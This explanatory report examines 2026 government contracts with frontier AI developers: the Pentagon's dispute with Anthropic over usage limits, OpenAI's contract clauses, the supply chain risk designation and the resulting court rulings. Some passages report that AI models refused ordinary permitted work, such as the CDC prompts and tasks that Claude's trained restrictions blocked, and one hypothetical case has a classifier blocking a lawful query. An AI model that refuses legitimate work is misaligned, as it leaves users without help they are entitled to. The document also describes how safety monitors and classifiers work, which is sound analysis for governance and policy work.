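# Public-private partnerships in AI governance and the limits of government reliance on frontier model developers

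## What governments buy from and agree with frontier AI developers

In a public-private partnership in AI governance, a government relies on a private company for an AI system, for knowledge about that system, or for a promise about the company's conduct. Most of these partnerships concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a company adjusts as it trains the model on huge amounts of text and other data. Once trained, the model can answer questions, write software and analyse documents. With access to tools, it can also carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model's developer is the company that trains it and decides how it behaves.

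For mostly practical reasons, the leading developers are private companies, and governments mostly buy access from them. Training a frontier model takes data centres full of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, and scarce researchers whom civil-service pay cannot easily attract. A company spreads that cost over millions of customers, but a government that trained its own model would bear all of it and would have to pay it repeatedly to keep up.

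Five public bodies do much of the buying, rule-writing and testing. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) buys models for military and intelligence work. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for civilian agencies and runs USAi, a shared platform where federal staff can use several developers' models. The White House's Office of Management and Budget writes the instructions agencies follow when buying and using AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government.

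### How this differs from a toll road

The phrase "public-private partnership" comes from infrastructure. The World Bank's *PPP Reference Guide* (2021) notes that no single definition is internationally accepted and uses a broad one: a long-term contract under which a private party provides a public asset or service, bears significant risk and management responsibility, and is paid based on performance.

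In a toll road partnership, for example, the government grants a company a concession, which the *Topic Guide Public Private Partnerships* defines as the right to operate and profit from an otherwise public asset in exchange for a fee or other payment. The company builds or repairs the road, maintains it and collects tolls for perhaps thirty years, then hands it back. The contract gives each risk to the party best able to manage it, so the company might bear the cost of a late bridge and the state the cost of a change in planning law. According to PPP Certification, such contracts are long because the transfer of risk has to cover much of the asset's life to be effective. A company that must maintain the road for decades has a reason to build it well.

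Under an agreement for a frontier model, the state never owns the model. When the agreement ends, the state keeps its own data and whatever the model produced for it. The terms are short. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, won an agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025 that was to last two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Any one model may not last that long. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes a remark at a May 2026 court hearing that AI in three months' time would be "totally different from the AI of today".

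A new version of a model also differs from an ordinary software update. The California court found that Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model and has to train a new one, which completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. An agency that signs for two years of access to "the latest model" is buying something that neither party can fully describe when they sign, whereas a highways department can specify the width and surface of the road it wants.

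Risk is also harder to hand over. If a model misreads an intelligence report, the agency that acted on it has to answer for the result. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, make this point about armed forces in particular: the state stays legally accountable for military action while it leans more and more on commercial suppliers. (Their paper is conceptual, offers no data and promotes a system design of their own, but on this point it is hard to dispute.)

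Short terms keep the state from being tied to obsolete technology, as it would be under a thirty-year contract for a 2025 model. Renting also leaves the developer with the risk that its model falls behind. But the state gives up the long period in which it could hold the developer to the agreement, as a road authority can with its contractor.

### Purchases, testing agreements and voluntary commitments

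In a purchase, the government pays for the right to use a model, while the developer keeps the model itself. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The developers are not guaranteed the full amount. Government work also brings security clearances, which make developers eligible for more of it. Anthropic obtained its Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting.

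The developer usually attaches a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with the model. These rules can matter more to both sides than the price. In March 2026, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier because the company refused to drop two of its rules, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

More law governs purchases than any of the other arrangements. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its challenge to that exclusion, sets out the ordinary powers of a federal buyer. An agency can end a contract because the supplier broke it or because ending it is in the government's interest. It can also order changes within the contract's general scope, negotiate the removal of a subcontractor, and decline to give the next contract to a company it judges not to be "responsible". A supplier that objects can go to court.

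Under a testing agreement, which involves no sale, the developer lets government specialists examine a model, often before release and sometimes with its safeguards removed, to find out whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The government learns early what is coming but normally gains no right to stop the release. In return, the developer gets expert scrutiny, some of it informed by classified knowledge that no company has, and can tell customers that outsiders have examined the model.

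Governments can also learn about a model early without a formal testing agreement. The California court noted that Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model before letting anyone outside the company use it, and later gave government partners access. This happened in the spring of 2026, weeks after the Pentagon had excluded the company, when the government was trying to learn what Mythos could do while also trying to remove another Anthropic model from its systems.

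Voluntary commitments are even less binding. A company publicly promises a government that it will, for example, test its models for dangerous abilities or protect their weights from theft, but no court or agency can enforce the promise itself. The White House accord of September 2026 is the most prominent recent case. The government quickly gets a public standard without legislation, while the company gets credit for responsible conduct and perhaps hopes that lawmakers will be slower to write stricter rules.

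One developer can be party to all of these arrangements at once, and the same promise can be easier to enforce in one than in another. For example, a company might promise to give thirty days' notice before it changes a model. If it gives no notice, an agency can withhold payment or end the deal when the promise is a term of its contract, but can only complain when the company made the promise at a press conference. The consequences of breaking an arrangement are therefore more informative than its label.

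### One request, from the screen to the model

If a Pentagon analyst asks an AI application to compare forty field reports and list where they contradict one another, up to four companies may be involved in providing the answer. In June 2026, the GSA named their roles in a draft contract clause, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) summarises.

The request goes first to the service provider, which delivers the finished application to the government, and then to a system the integrator assembled. The integrator chose the model, wrote the standing instructions that accompany every request, and connected the document store from which the system fetches the forty reports. The system sends the request, instructions and reports to the cloud operator, whose servers run the model, and the answer returns along the same path. The developer that trained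 the model may be several contracts away from the analyst.

One company often fills more than one role. From late 2024, American defence and intelligence agencies got Claude through Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon Web Services. Roughly speaking, Palantir was both service provider and integrator, and Amazon was the cloud operator. In such a chain, the developer can be far removed from the customer. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, warn contractors that some AI providers may have no contract with the government and may not know they are supporting federal work.

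Contracts and security rules narrow each party's powers, but in outline they look like this for the analyst's request:

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Its own requests and answers | Which tools its staff use, and for what | Access for its own staff |
| Service provider | Traffic through the application | The application and its list of users | The application |
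| Integrator | Traffic through the system it configured | Instructions, documents and filters around the model; the choice of model | The link to a given model |
| Cloud operator | Activity on its servers | Hosting and security settings | The running model |
| Developer | Nothing on Pentagon systems | The behaviour of the next version | Nothing already running there; only the supply of later versions |

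The developer's row has been the subject of litigation. In August 2026 the California court found, based on Anthropic's unrebutted evidence, that the company cannot read the Pentagon's prompts and cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running there. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The usage policy therefore binds the Pentagon only on paper, and nobody at Anthropic would know if the analyst asked for something it forbids.

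A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington considered the same facts under a different statute and reached the opposite result. Anthropic had told the judges that it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The two courts' technical findings are compatible. A developer has no control over the copy running today but a great deal over the one that will replace it, which matters a lot because each version lasts months rather than decades.

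Training also affects the copy a government is using today. A refusal trained into a model stays in it wherever it is deployed, and works without the developer monitoring its use. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested.

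A developer has more control over how its model is used on an ordinary commercial service. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens and sometimes intervene. Engineers call these safeguards, together with the model's trained refusals, a safety stack. In 2025 this version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, presumably because questions about disease can resemble questions about weapons. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the California court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or disliked the solution.

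When an AI system refuses a request, the user may have trouble finding out where the refusal came from, because a filter in the application, an instruction from the integrator and the developer's training can all produce refusals that look alike on the screen. Wei and Shu use the term "audit asymmetry" for the wider problem that an operator who knows a system mainly through its supplier's documents may be unable to reconstruct why it withheld an answer.

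The GSA can quickly cut off access to a model. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026, the GSA immediately suspended Claude on USAi, and the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, also blocked access. The following Monday, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which would ideally happen before access is cut off. The Pentagon, which had Claude in its working systems, gave itself six months to stop using it.

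### Who decides, who depends on whom, and what lasts

One question in every arrangement between a government and a frontier AI developer is who decides what a model may do. The developer's usage policy or an engineer's choice in training may have already settled part of this, even when an official thinks the decision is the government's.

Governments and frontier AI developers depend on each other. Governments need models that they cannot readily build, and developers want revenue and clearances that only governments can give. How much each side depends on the other varies by agency and shifts whenever a rival developer catches up.

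Contracts and voluntary pledges are not durable, because the government can end a contract, and a company can drop a pledge, whenever it wants to. A durable rule is one that no single official or company can change alone and that stays in force after either side changes its mind.

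## How military contracts divide control over a model

When the Pentagon and a developer disagree about what a model may do, each side's options depend on the kind of contract between them. The Pentagon gets frontier models through standard federal contracts, through other transaction agreements, and as part of systems it buys from integrators. The developer's rights differ a good deal across these three routes.

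### What each kind of contract allows

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchasing, governs standard contracts and supplies default clauses and a process for handling disputes. The government keeps its usual powers to order changes and to end the contract in its own interest (termination for convenience). A supplier that objects can bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. But *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that the supplier typically has to keep performing while the claim is pending, and that the remedy is usually money.

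If the Pentagon used a model in a way that a standard contract forbids, the developer would normally have to keep the model available, file a claim and wait, possibly for years. It would then have to put a figure on its loss, which is hard when its objection was moral and the Pentagon paid in full.

The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to an other transaction agreement, and the parties have only the termination rights and remedies they negotiated, within the limits of federal law. They may include the standard disputes procedure in the agreement. A developer with strong bargaining power could in principle obtain a right to suspend service as soon as the Pentagon broke a usage rule, while a weaker one might get no useful remedy. Outsiders cannot tell which terms a developer obtained without seeing the agreement's text.

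Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was of this kind. The Intercept, a news site, sued for the paperwork on it and on parallel agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the site obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In these documents, the companies agree to build prototypes that will "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

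When a model reaches the Pentagon through an integrator, the developer has a commercial contract with the integrator, and the integrator has a government contract with the Pentagon. The two contracts may permit different uses and set different consequences for a breach, and the developer and the Pentagon may have no claim against each other.

The Pentagon's access to Claude through Palantir complicated its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a wartime use of Claude that their contract with "our Prime contractor" clearly permitted. He was relying on the terms of a contract between two companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reports that the questioning was a comment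 by one unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and that Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop the use.

### The January 2026 memo

In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's senior leaders and commanders what he wanted from AI suppliers (Department of War, 2026). Most of the six-page memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as people intend.

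Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. This language allows the Pentagon to use a model for anything the law permits, even where the developer's usage policy forbids it. According to a law-firm note on LexBlog, the Pentagon had not yet released the wording.

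Another sentence in the same paragraph may matter more. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He set no deadline for this and made no official responsible for it. The scope of the requirement is also unclear. A usage policy is a document that a developer can waive without changing the model, so on a narrow reading Hegseth asked only for waivers. Tillipman thinks the sentence can reasonably cover the safety stack as well, including a model's trained refusals. Her reading is probably better, because Hegseth wrote of models, not contracts, and had complained one sentence earlier of ideological "tuning", which developers do in training.

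Hegseth also told Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive Pentagon requirements that no statute imposes, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed. The Pentagon's AI office was to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo. A developer whose contract relies on Pentagon policy to limit what the Pentagon may do is therefore relying on policy that the Pentagon has said it will revise.

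When the memo arrived, Anthropic and the Pentagon had been negotiating since the autumn of 2025 over a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million staff access to commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the Pentagon expanded those talks and demanded that the company drop its usage policy for every present and future deployment.

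### Anthropic's bans and OpenAI's references to existing law

Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for the military. An addendum to its usage policy let national security customers analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, for example, which civilian customers may not do. In the talks, Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses" with two exceptions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons for both exceptions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He justified the exception for mass domestic surveillance by citing gaps in the law, pointing out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets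 with no human involved, may prove critical to national defence, but thought present models too unreliable to run them. He said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research on the problem.

The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to do either, but the two sides could not agree on the wording. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's last offer included "legalese" that would let it disregard the safeguards at will.

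OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon announced that it would exclude Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains several of the agreement's clauses and surveillance language that the parties added by 2 March, after protests from users and from staff at OpenAI and Google.

| | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI published |
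|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where lawful | No "intentional" domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
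| Other automated decisions | No exception | No high-stakes decisions where the same rules require human approval |
| Technical control | None over a model running on Pentagon systems, apart from what training built in | Cloud only, with a safety stack that OpenAI runs and updates |

The difference is clearest in the weapons clauses. Anthropic's ban would have held even if the Pentagon had approved fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's clause applies only where another rule requires human control, so it would prohibit nothing if the Pentagon dropped its rule and no statute or regulation imposed the same requirement. OpenAI responds that its models run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less convincing for a weapon that stays connected and receives its targets from a data centre.

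On surveillance, the February text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The March text improves on this by barring the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, a group that includes citizens and permanent residents. It also states that the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

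The March clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and a list of those laws. This might mean only that the ban agrees with the law, in which case the ban applies independently of those laws, or that the ban extends no further than the law, in which case it adds nothing. Tillipman leans towards the second reading because OpenAI's agreement defines its limits by reference to legal authorities that the Pentagon itself interprets and applies. The sentence about purchased data is the best evidence on OpenAI's side. Buying such data is often legal, so a ban on using it to track Americans goes beyond existing law and meets part of Amodei's objection. But a Pentagon lawyer would be quick to point out that the sentence only states what one party understands another clause to prohibit, which is weaker than prohibiting it directly.

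The word "intentionally" causes more difficulty. Tillipman worries that it may "swallow the prohibition", because compliance could depend on how the user describes the task. There is a precedent in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which forbids agencies to target Americans intentionally. The National Security Agency has still used it to gather a great many Americans' messages while targeting the foreigners they wrote to. The agency calls this incidental collection, and it is lawful. OpenAI says the Pentagon has affirmed that its intelligence agencies will not use the service without a new agreement, which reduces the risk. But other parts of the Pentagon also analyse data about people, and the published clauses do not define surveillance.

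OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits. That phrase appears in OpenAI's commentary but not in the published clauses. The clauses specify a version of only one document, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which they cite by its date, 25 January 2023. They name the surveillance statutes without specifying a version and refer to "Department policy" without a date, while "applicable law" would ordinarily mean the law in force when someone uses the system. Other parts of the contract may be more specific, but the interpretation of a law can change even if the contract fixes its text. After 2001 the government persuaded a secret court that nearly every American's phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations, without Congress having to change the wording of the law.

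OpenAI trusts its safety stack more than any contract clause. It says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack, can update the classifiers that check how people use the model, and has security-cleared staff involved. Tillipman agrees that this may be the most meaningful protection, because a filter, unlike a contract claim, can stop a use as it happens. The stack does not appear in the clauses OpenAI has published, so outsiders have only the company's description to go on. If that description is accurate, OpenAI accepted looser contract language but kept the means to monitor and block uses, while Anthropic held out for stricter language but had no way to see what the Pentagon did with Claude on the Pentagon's own systems.

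### What has changed since March 2026

OpenAI has posted no further amendments to its published clauses since 2 March. More companies have accepted the Pentagon's position. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put several companies' technology on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", the broadcaster DW reported. Google's agreement lets the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story carried by Hiru News.

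The terms of these deals remain largely hidden, so outsiders can draw only tentative conclusions about them. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) counted eight companies with such deals and complained on 2 July that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails. The 180-day period in Hegseth's memo ended six days later. In October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reported that the newer deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models.

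In September, Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, which expanded the July 2025 prototype deal, included a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both parties, shows that OpenAI agreed to a version labelled P00003 on 6 February, three weeks before it announced its classified agreement. OpenAI says that the text containing the refusal clause was an early draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the Pentagon removed it.

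It is unclear whose account of the final text is correct. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. But OpenAI's denial is flat and specific, and the release of the complete contract would show if it were false. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse. That fits Tillipman's reading of the January memo, which is that the Pentagon wants to be free of technical limits as well as written ones.

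### An analyst's query that the safety stack blocks

In a hypothetical case, a Pentagon analyst tracing the finances of a foreign arms broker asks an OpenAI model to search a database of payment records, which the Pentagon bought lawfully, for everyone who did business with the broker in the past year. The results include forty Americans. A classifier in the safety stack treats the answer as surveillance of US persons and blocks it, although every lawyer involved considers the query lawful.

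The published clauses do not forbid the query. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, and the March language covers only intentional surveillance of Americans, while the analyst's target was a foreigner. But the clauses do not oblige OpenAI to supply an answer either, because permission to use a system for every lawful purpose is not a promise that the system will perform every lawful task. OpenAI could add that the sentence granting the permission also requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and that its safety stack is one of them. The Pentagon could reply that the same sentence mentions "operational requirements", and that an urgent investigation is one.

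Tillipman raises this conflict between the safety stack and the any-lawful-use standard and calls it unresolved. Based on the published wording alone, OpenAI seems to have a slightly stronger case. A clause on minimal refusal rates would reverse that, because refusing a lawful request would then count against OpenAI's performance of the contract. The dispute over version P00003 matters so much for this reason.

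In the moment, whether the analyst gets an answer depends on the OpenAI staff who set the classifier's threshold, perhaps weeks earlier and without this query in mind. The analyst's unit can ask OpenAI's cleared engineers to adjust the filter. The engineers would be under some pressure to agree, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees at a company meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The analyst can also put the question to another developer's model.

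The Pentagon's next options depend on the form of the contract. Under a standard contract, an official could order OpenAI to change the filter, provided the change fell within the contract's scope, and OpenAI would typically have to comply first and dispute the order later. Under an other transaction agreement, the Pentagon would have whatever rights the parties wrote down, which could include escalating the complaint to senior executives or merely leaving the agreement. If the model had come through an integrator, the Pentagon would complain to the integrator, which can change its own filters but not OpenAI's. OpenAI never said which form its agreement takes, but an other transaction agreement is most likely because P00003 expanded the 2025 prototype deal.

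Suppose instead that the classifier lets the answer through, and the analyst looks up each of the forty Americans by name. OpenAI finds out a month later and considers this deliberate tracking. Its stated remedy is to terminate the contract, but by then the searches are over, and termination would also take the model away from every other military user. If a court later disagreed with OpenAI's reading of "deliberate", the company would be in breach. The government might also stop OpenAI from withdrawing the model. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was ready if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

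Anthropic's terms would not have stopped the original query either, since forty names from one search are hardly mass surveillance. The two companies' terms could lead to different results for a larger search. If the analyst asked for the payments of every resident of Ohio, Anthropic's ban would apply even if the search were lawful. Under OpenAI's terms, the Pentagon could argue that it was looking for the broker's associates and that the data on everyone else was incidental.

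### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's objection to suppliers' limits applies even if it has no wish to do what they forbid. The president and Congress, unlike the head of an AI company, are elected and answer for how the country fights. A company can also change its usage policy overnight because of a new owner or a bad quarter, and if every supplier wrote its own policy, the rules for military operations would depend on whose software the military was using. According to Toh and Mullins, Michael concluded from the quarrel that one private company cannot control the military's rules.

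Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for the company to answer. Anthropic denied wanting a role in military decisions and said it had proposed contract language to that effect. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it had sought such a role beyond its two limits, which it had offered to consider waiving in specific cases. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because a company can regard an offer to waive its limits on request as flexibility while the officer who has to make the request experiences it as a veto. Hegseth went further and told Congress that Anthropic's restrictions themselves created national security risks, according to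 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

Supporters of the Pentagon also argue that the limits were unnecessary. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) maintained that federal law already prohibits mass surveillance of citizens, that Pentagon policy already restricts autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic was asking for a contractual veto as well. This part of their case is weaker, because the law largely allows Amodei's example of purchased data, which most people would call mass surveillance, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons.

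The central claim is still strong, and Anthropic conceded much of it. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and may choose contractors who share its vision. The California court ruled for Anthropic on the exclusion, but it treated the choice of AI product as the Pentagon's to make and declined to say who should decide which uses are safe.

Tillipman would not let the companies decide either. She objects that the United States has drifted into "regulation by contract", in which deals between the government and individual suppliers settle questions about surveillance and lethal force that should be settled by statute. Unlike a statute, which legislators debate in public and which applies to everyone until they change it, a contract binds only its two parties, who often sign it in secret and can amend it whenever they both agree. Remedies for breach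 come too late to prevent a forbidden use. The administration is also cutting back the standard purchasing rules, so even more depends on what each company can negotiate.

Companies and agencies can change a contract faster than Congress can change a law. In the first days of March, OpenAI and the Pentagon improved their contract's surveillance clause because employees signed an open letter and customers switched to a rival's app. Altman announced the new terms on social media. The parties could just as easily weaken the clause next time, without public scrutiny.

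The Pentagon's argument from democracy also supports Tillipman's conclusion better than it supports the January memo. If elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, Congress has at least as good a claim as an appointed secretary, and a senator should not have to write letters to find out what the contracts contain. Competition among suppliers further strengthens her case. Altman told OpenAI's staff to expect at least one rival, presumably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." A limit in OpenAI's contract would not bind that rival, and the Pentagon could give it the work instead.

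## The government's power to exclude a supplier

A government that dislikes one supplier's terms can normally give the work to another. In early 2026 the Trump administration went further and barred the Pentagon's other contractors from using Anthropic's Claude on Pentagon work. It did so through a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Reuters, in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), called the move unprecedented.

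### From the ultimatum to the courts

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic staff and gave them until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply it, to take Claude without the restrictions. He called Anthropic's worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and the government did not dispute it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

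Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to do so. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He called the decision final.

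The justification came afterwards. On Monday 2 March, Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the risk it posed. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on the 4th. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never closed the deal. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. (The appeals court's opinion dates this order to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny.)

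Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's post and one of the two designations while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay.

The other designation stayed in force. On 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to pause it. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them for later. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but gave more weight to the harm of forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier of critical technology during a war. By then, the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts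 with the company.

In early June, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider, MLex reported. The court later combined the company's second petition with its first. Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, ruling for Anthropic on almost every claim. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

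On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and full appeals courts rarely agree to rehear cases.

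A court win for Anthropic may come too late to have much effect on the Pentagon's current systems. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that it had already moved about 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

### Two statutes for one exclusion

Congress passed the older statute in 2010 out of concern that a globalised computer industry had left military systems open to attack. The newer statute is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lin's judgment sets out the terms of the 2010 statute, and the D.C. Circuit's opinion of 25 September 2026 describes the 2018 one.

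| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | "Any person" may sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Findings the secretary must make | Exclusion is necessary, and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
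| Other safeguards | Consultation with purchasing officials; an explanation to Congress of the alternatives considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond |
| Exception | The secretary may limit disclosure in some circumstances | Notice can come later if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| What the secretary can bar | Supply to national security systems | Contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
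| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice |
| Outcome | Lin struck the designation down | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

The wording explains part of the split between the courts. An American company that openly argues over a contract is hard to describe as an adversary, but it certainly counts as "any person". The courts also reviewed different government actions. Lin reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's post as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 statute.

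But both courts also had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and whether it should have heard the company before acting. They gave opposite answers, even though both were applying the same Constitution.

Anthropic won most of its case in California but remained shut out of the Pentagon. After one of Lin's rulings, Michael announced that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had a point, because her orders against one designation did not affect the other.

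### Declining to buy and barring contractors

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude. The dispute is about what the government may tell other companies to do.

An aircraft manufacturer might use Claude to write maintenance manuals for a military jet, design parts for airliners, and run its payroll. If the Pentagon only stopped buying Claude for its own staff, the manufacturer could continue all three uses. Under the 2018 exclusion, as the D.C. Circuit described it in April, the manufacturer must stop using Claude for the military manuals but can keep using it for airliners and payroll. Under Hegseth's post of 27 February, it would have had to cut every commercial tie with Anthropic or risk its military business.

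There is a decent argument for the restriction on military work. If the Pentagon thinks a model might fail in combat, the danger is the same whether it buys the model directly or gets it inside another company's product. Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers that the government has suspended or barred. But the rule she cited makes an exception for off-the-shelf commercial items, which might well include the standard version of Claude. The rule would also require the government to suspend or bar Anthropic first, following the procedures for doing so.

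The government conceded to Judge Lin that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to end all commercial activity, and argued that he could not have meant it. Yet its lawyers would not agree to a court order blocking it. Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce the ban without announcing a penalty, by giving no more contracts to companies that ignored it.

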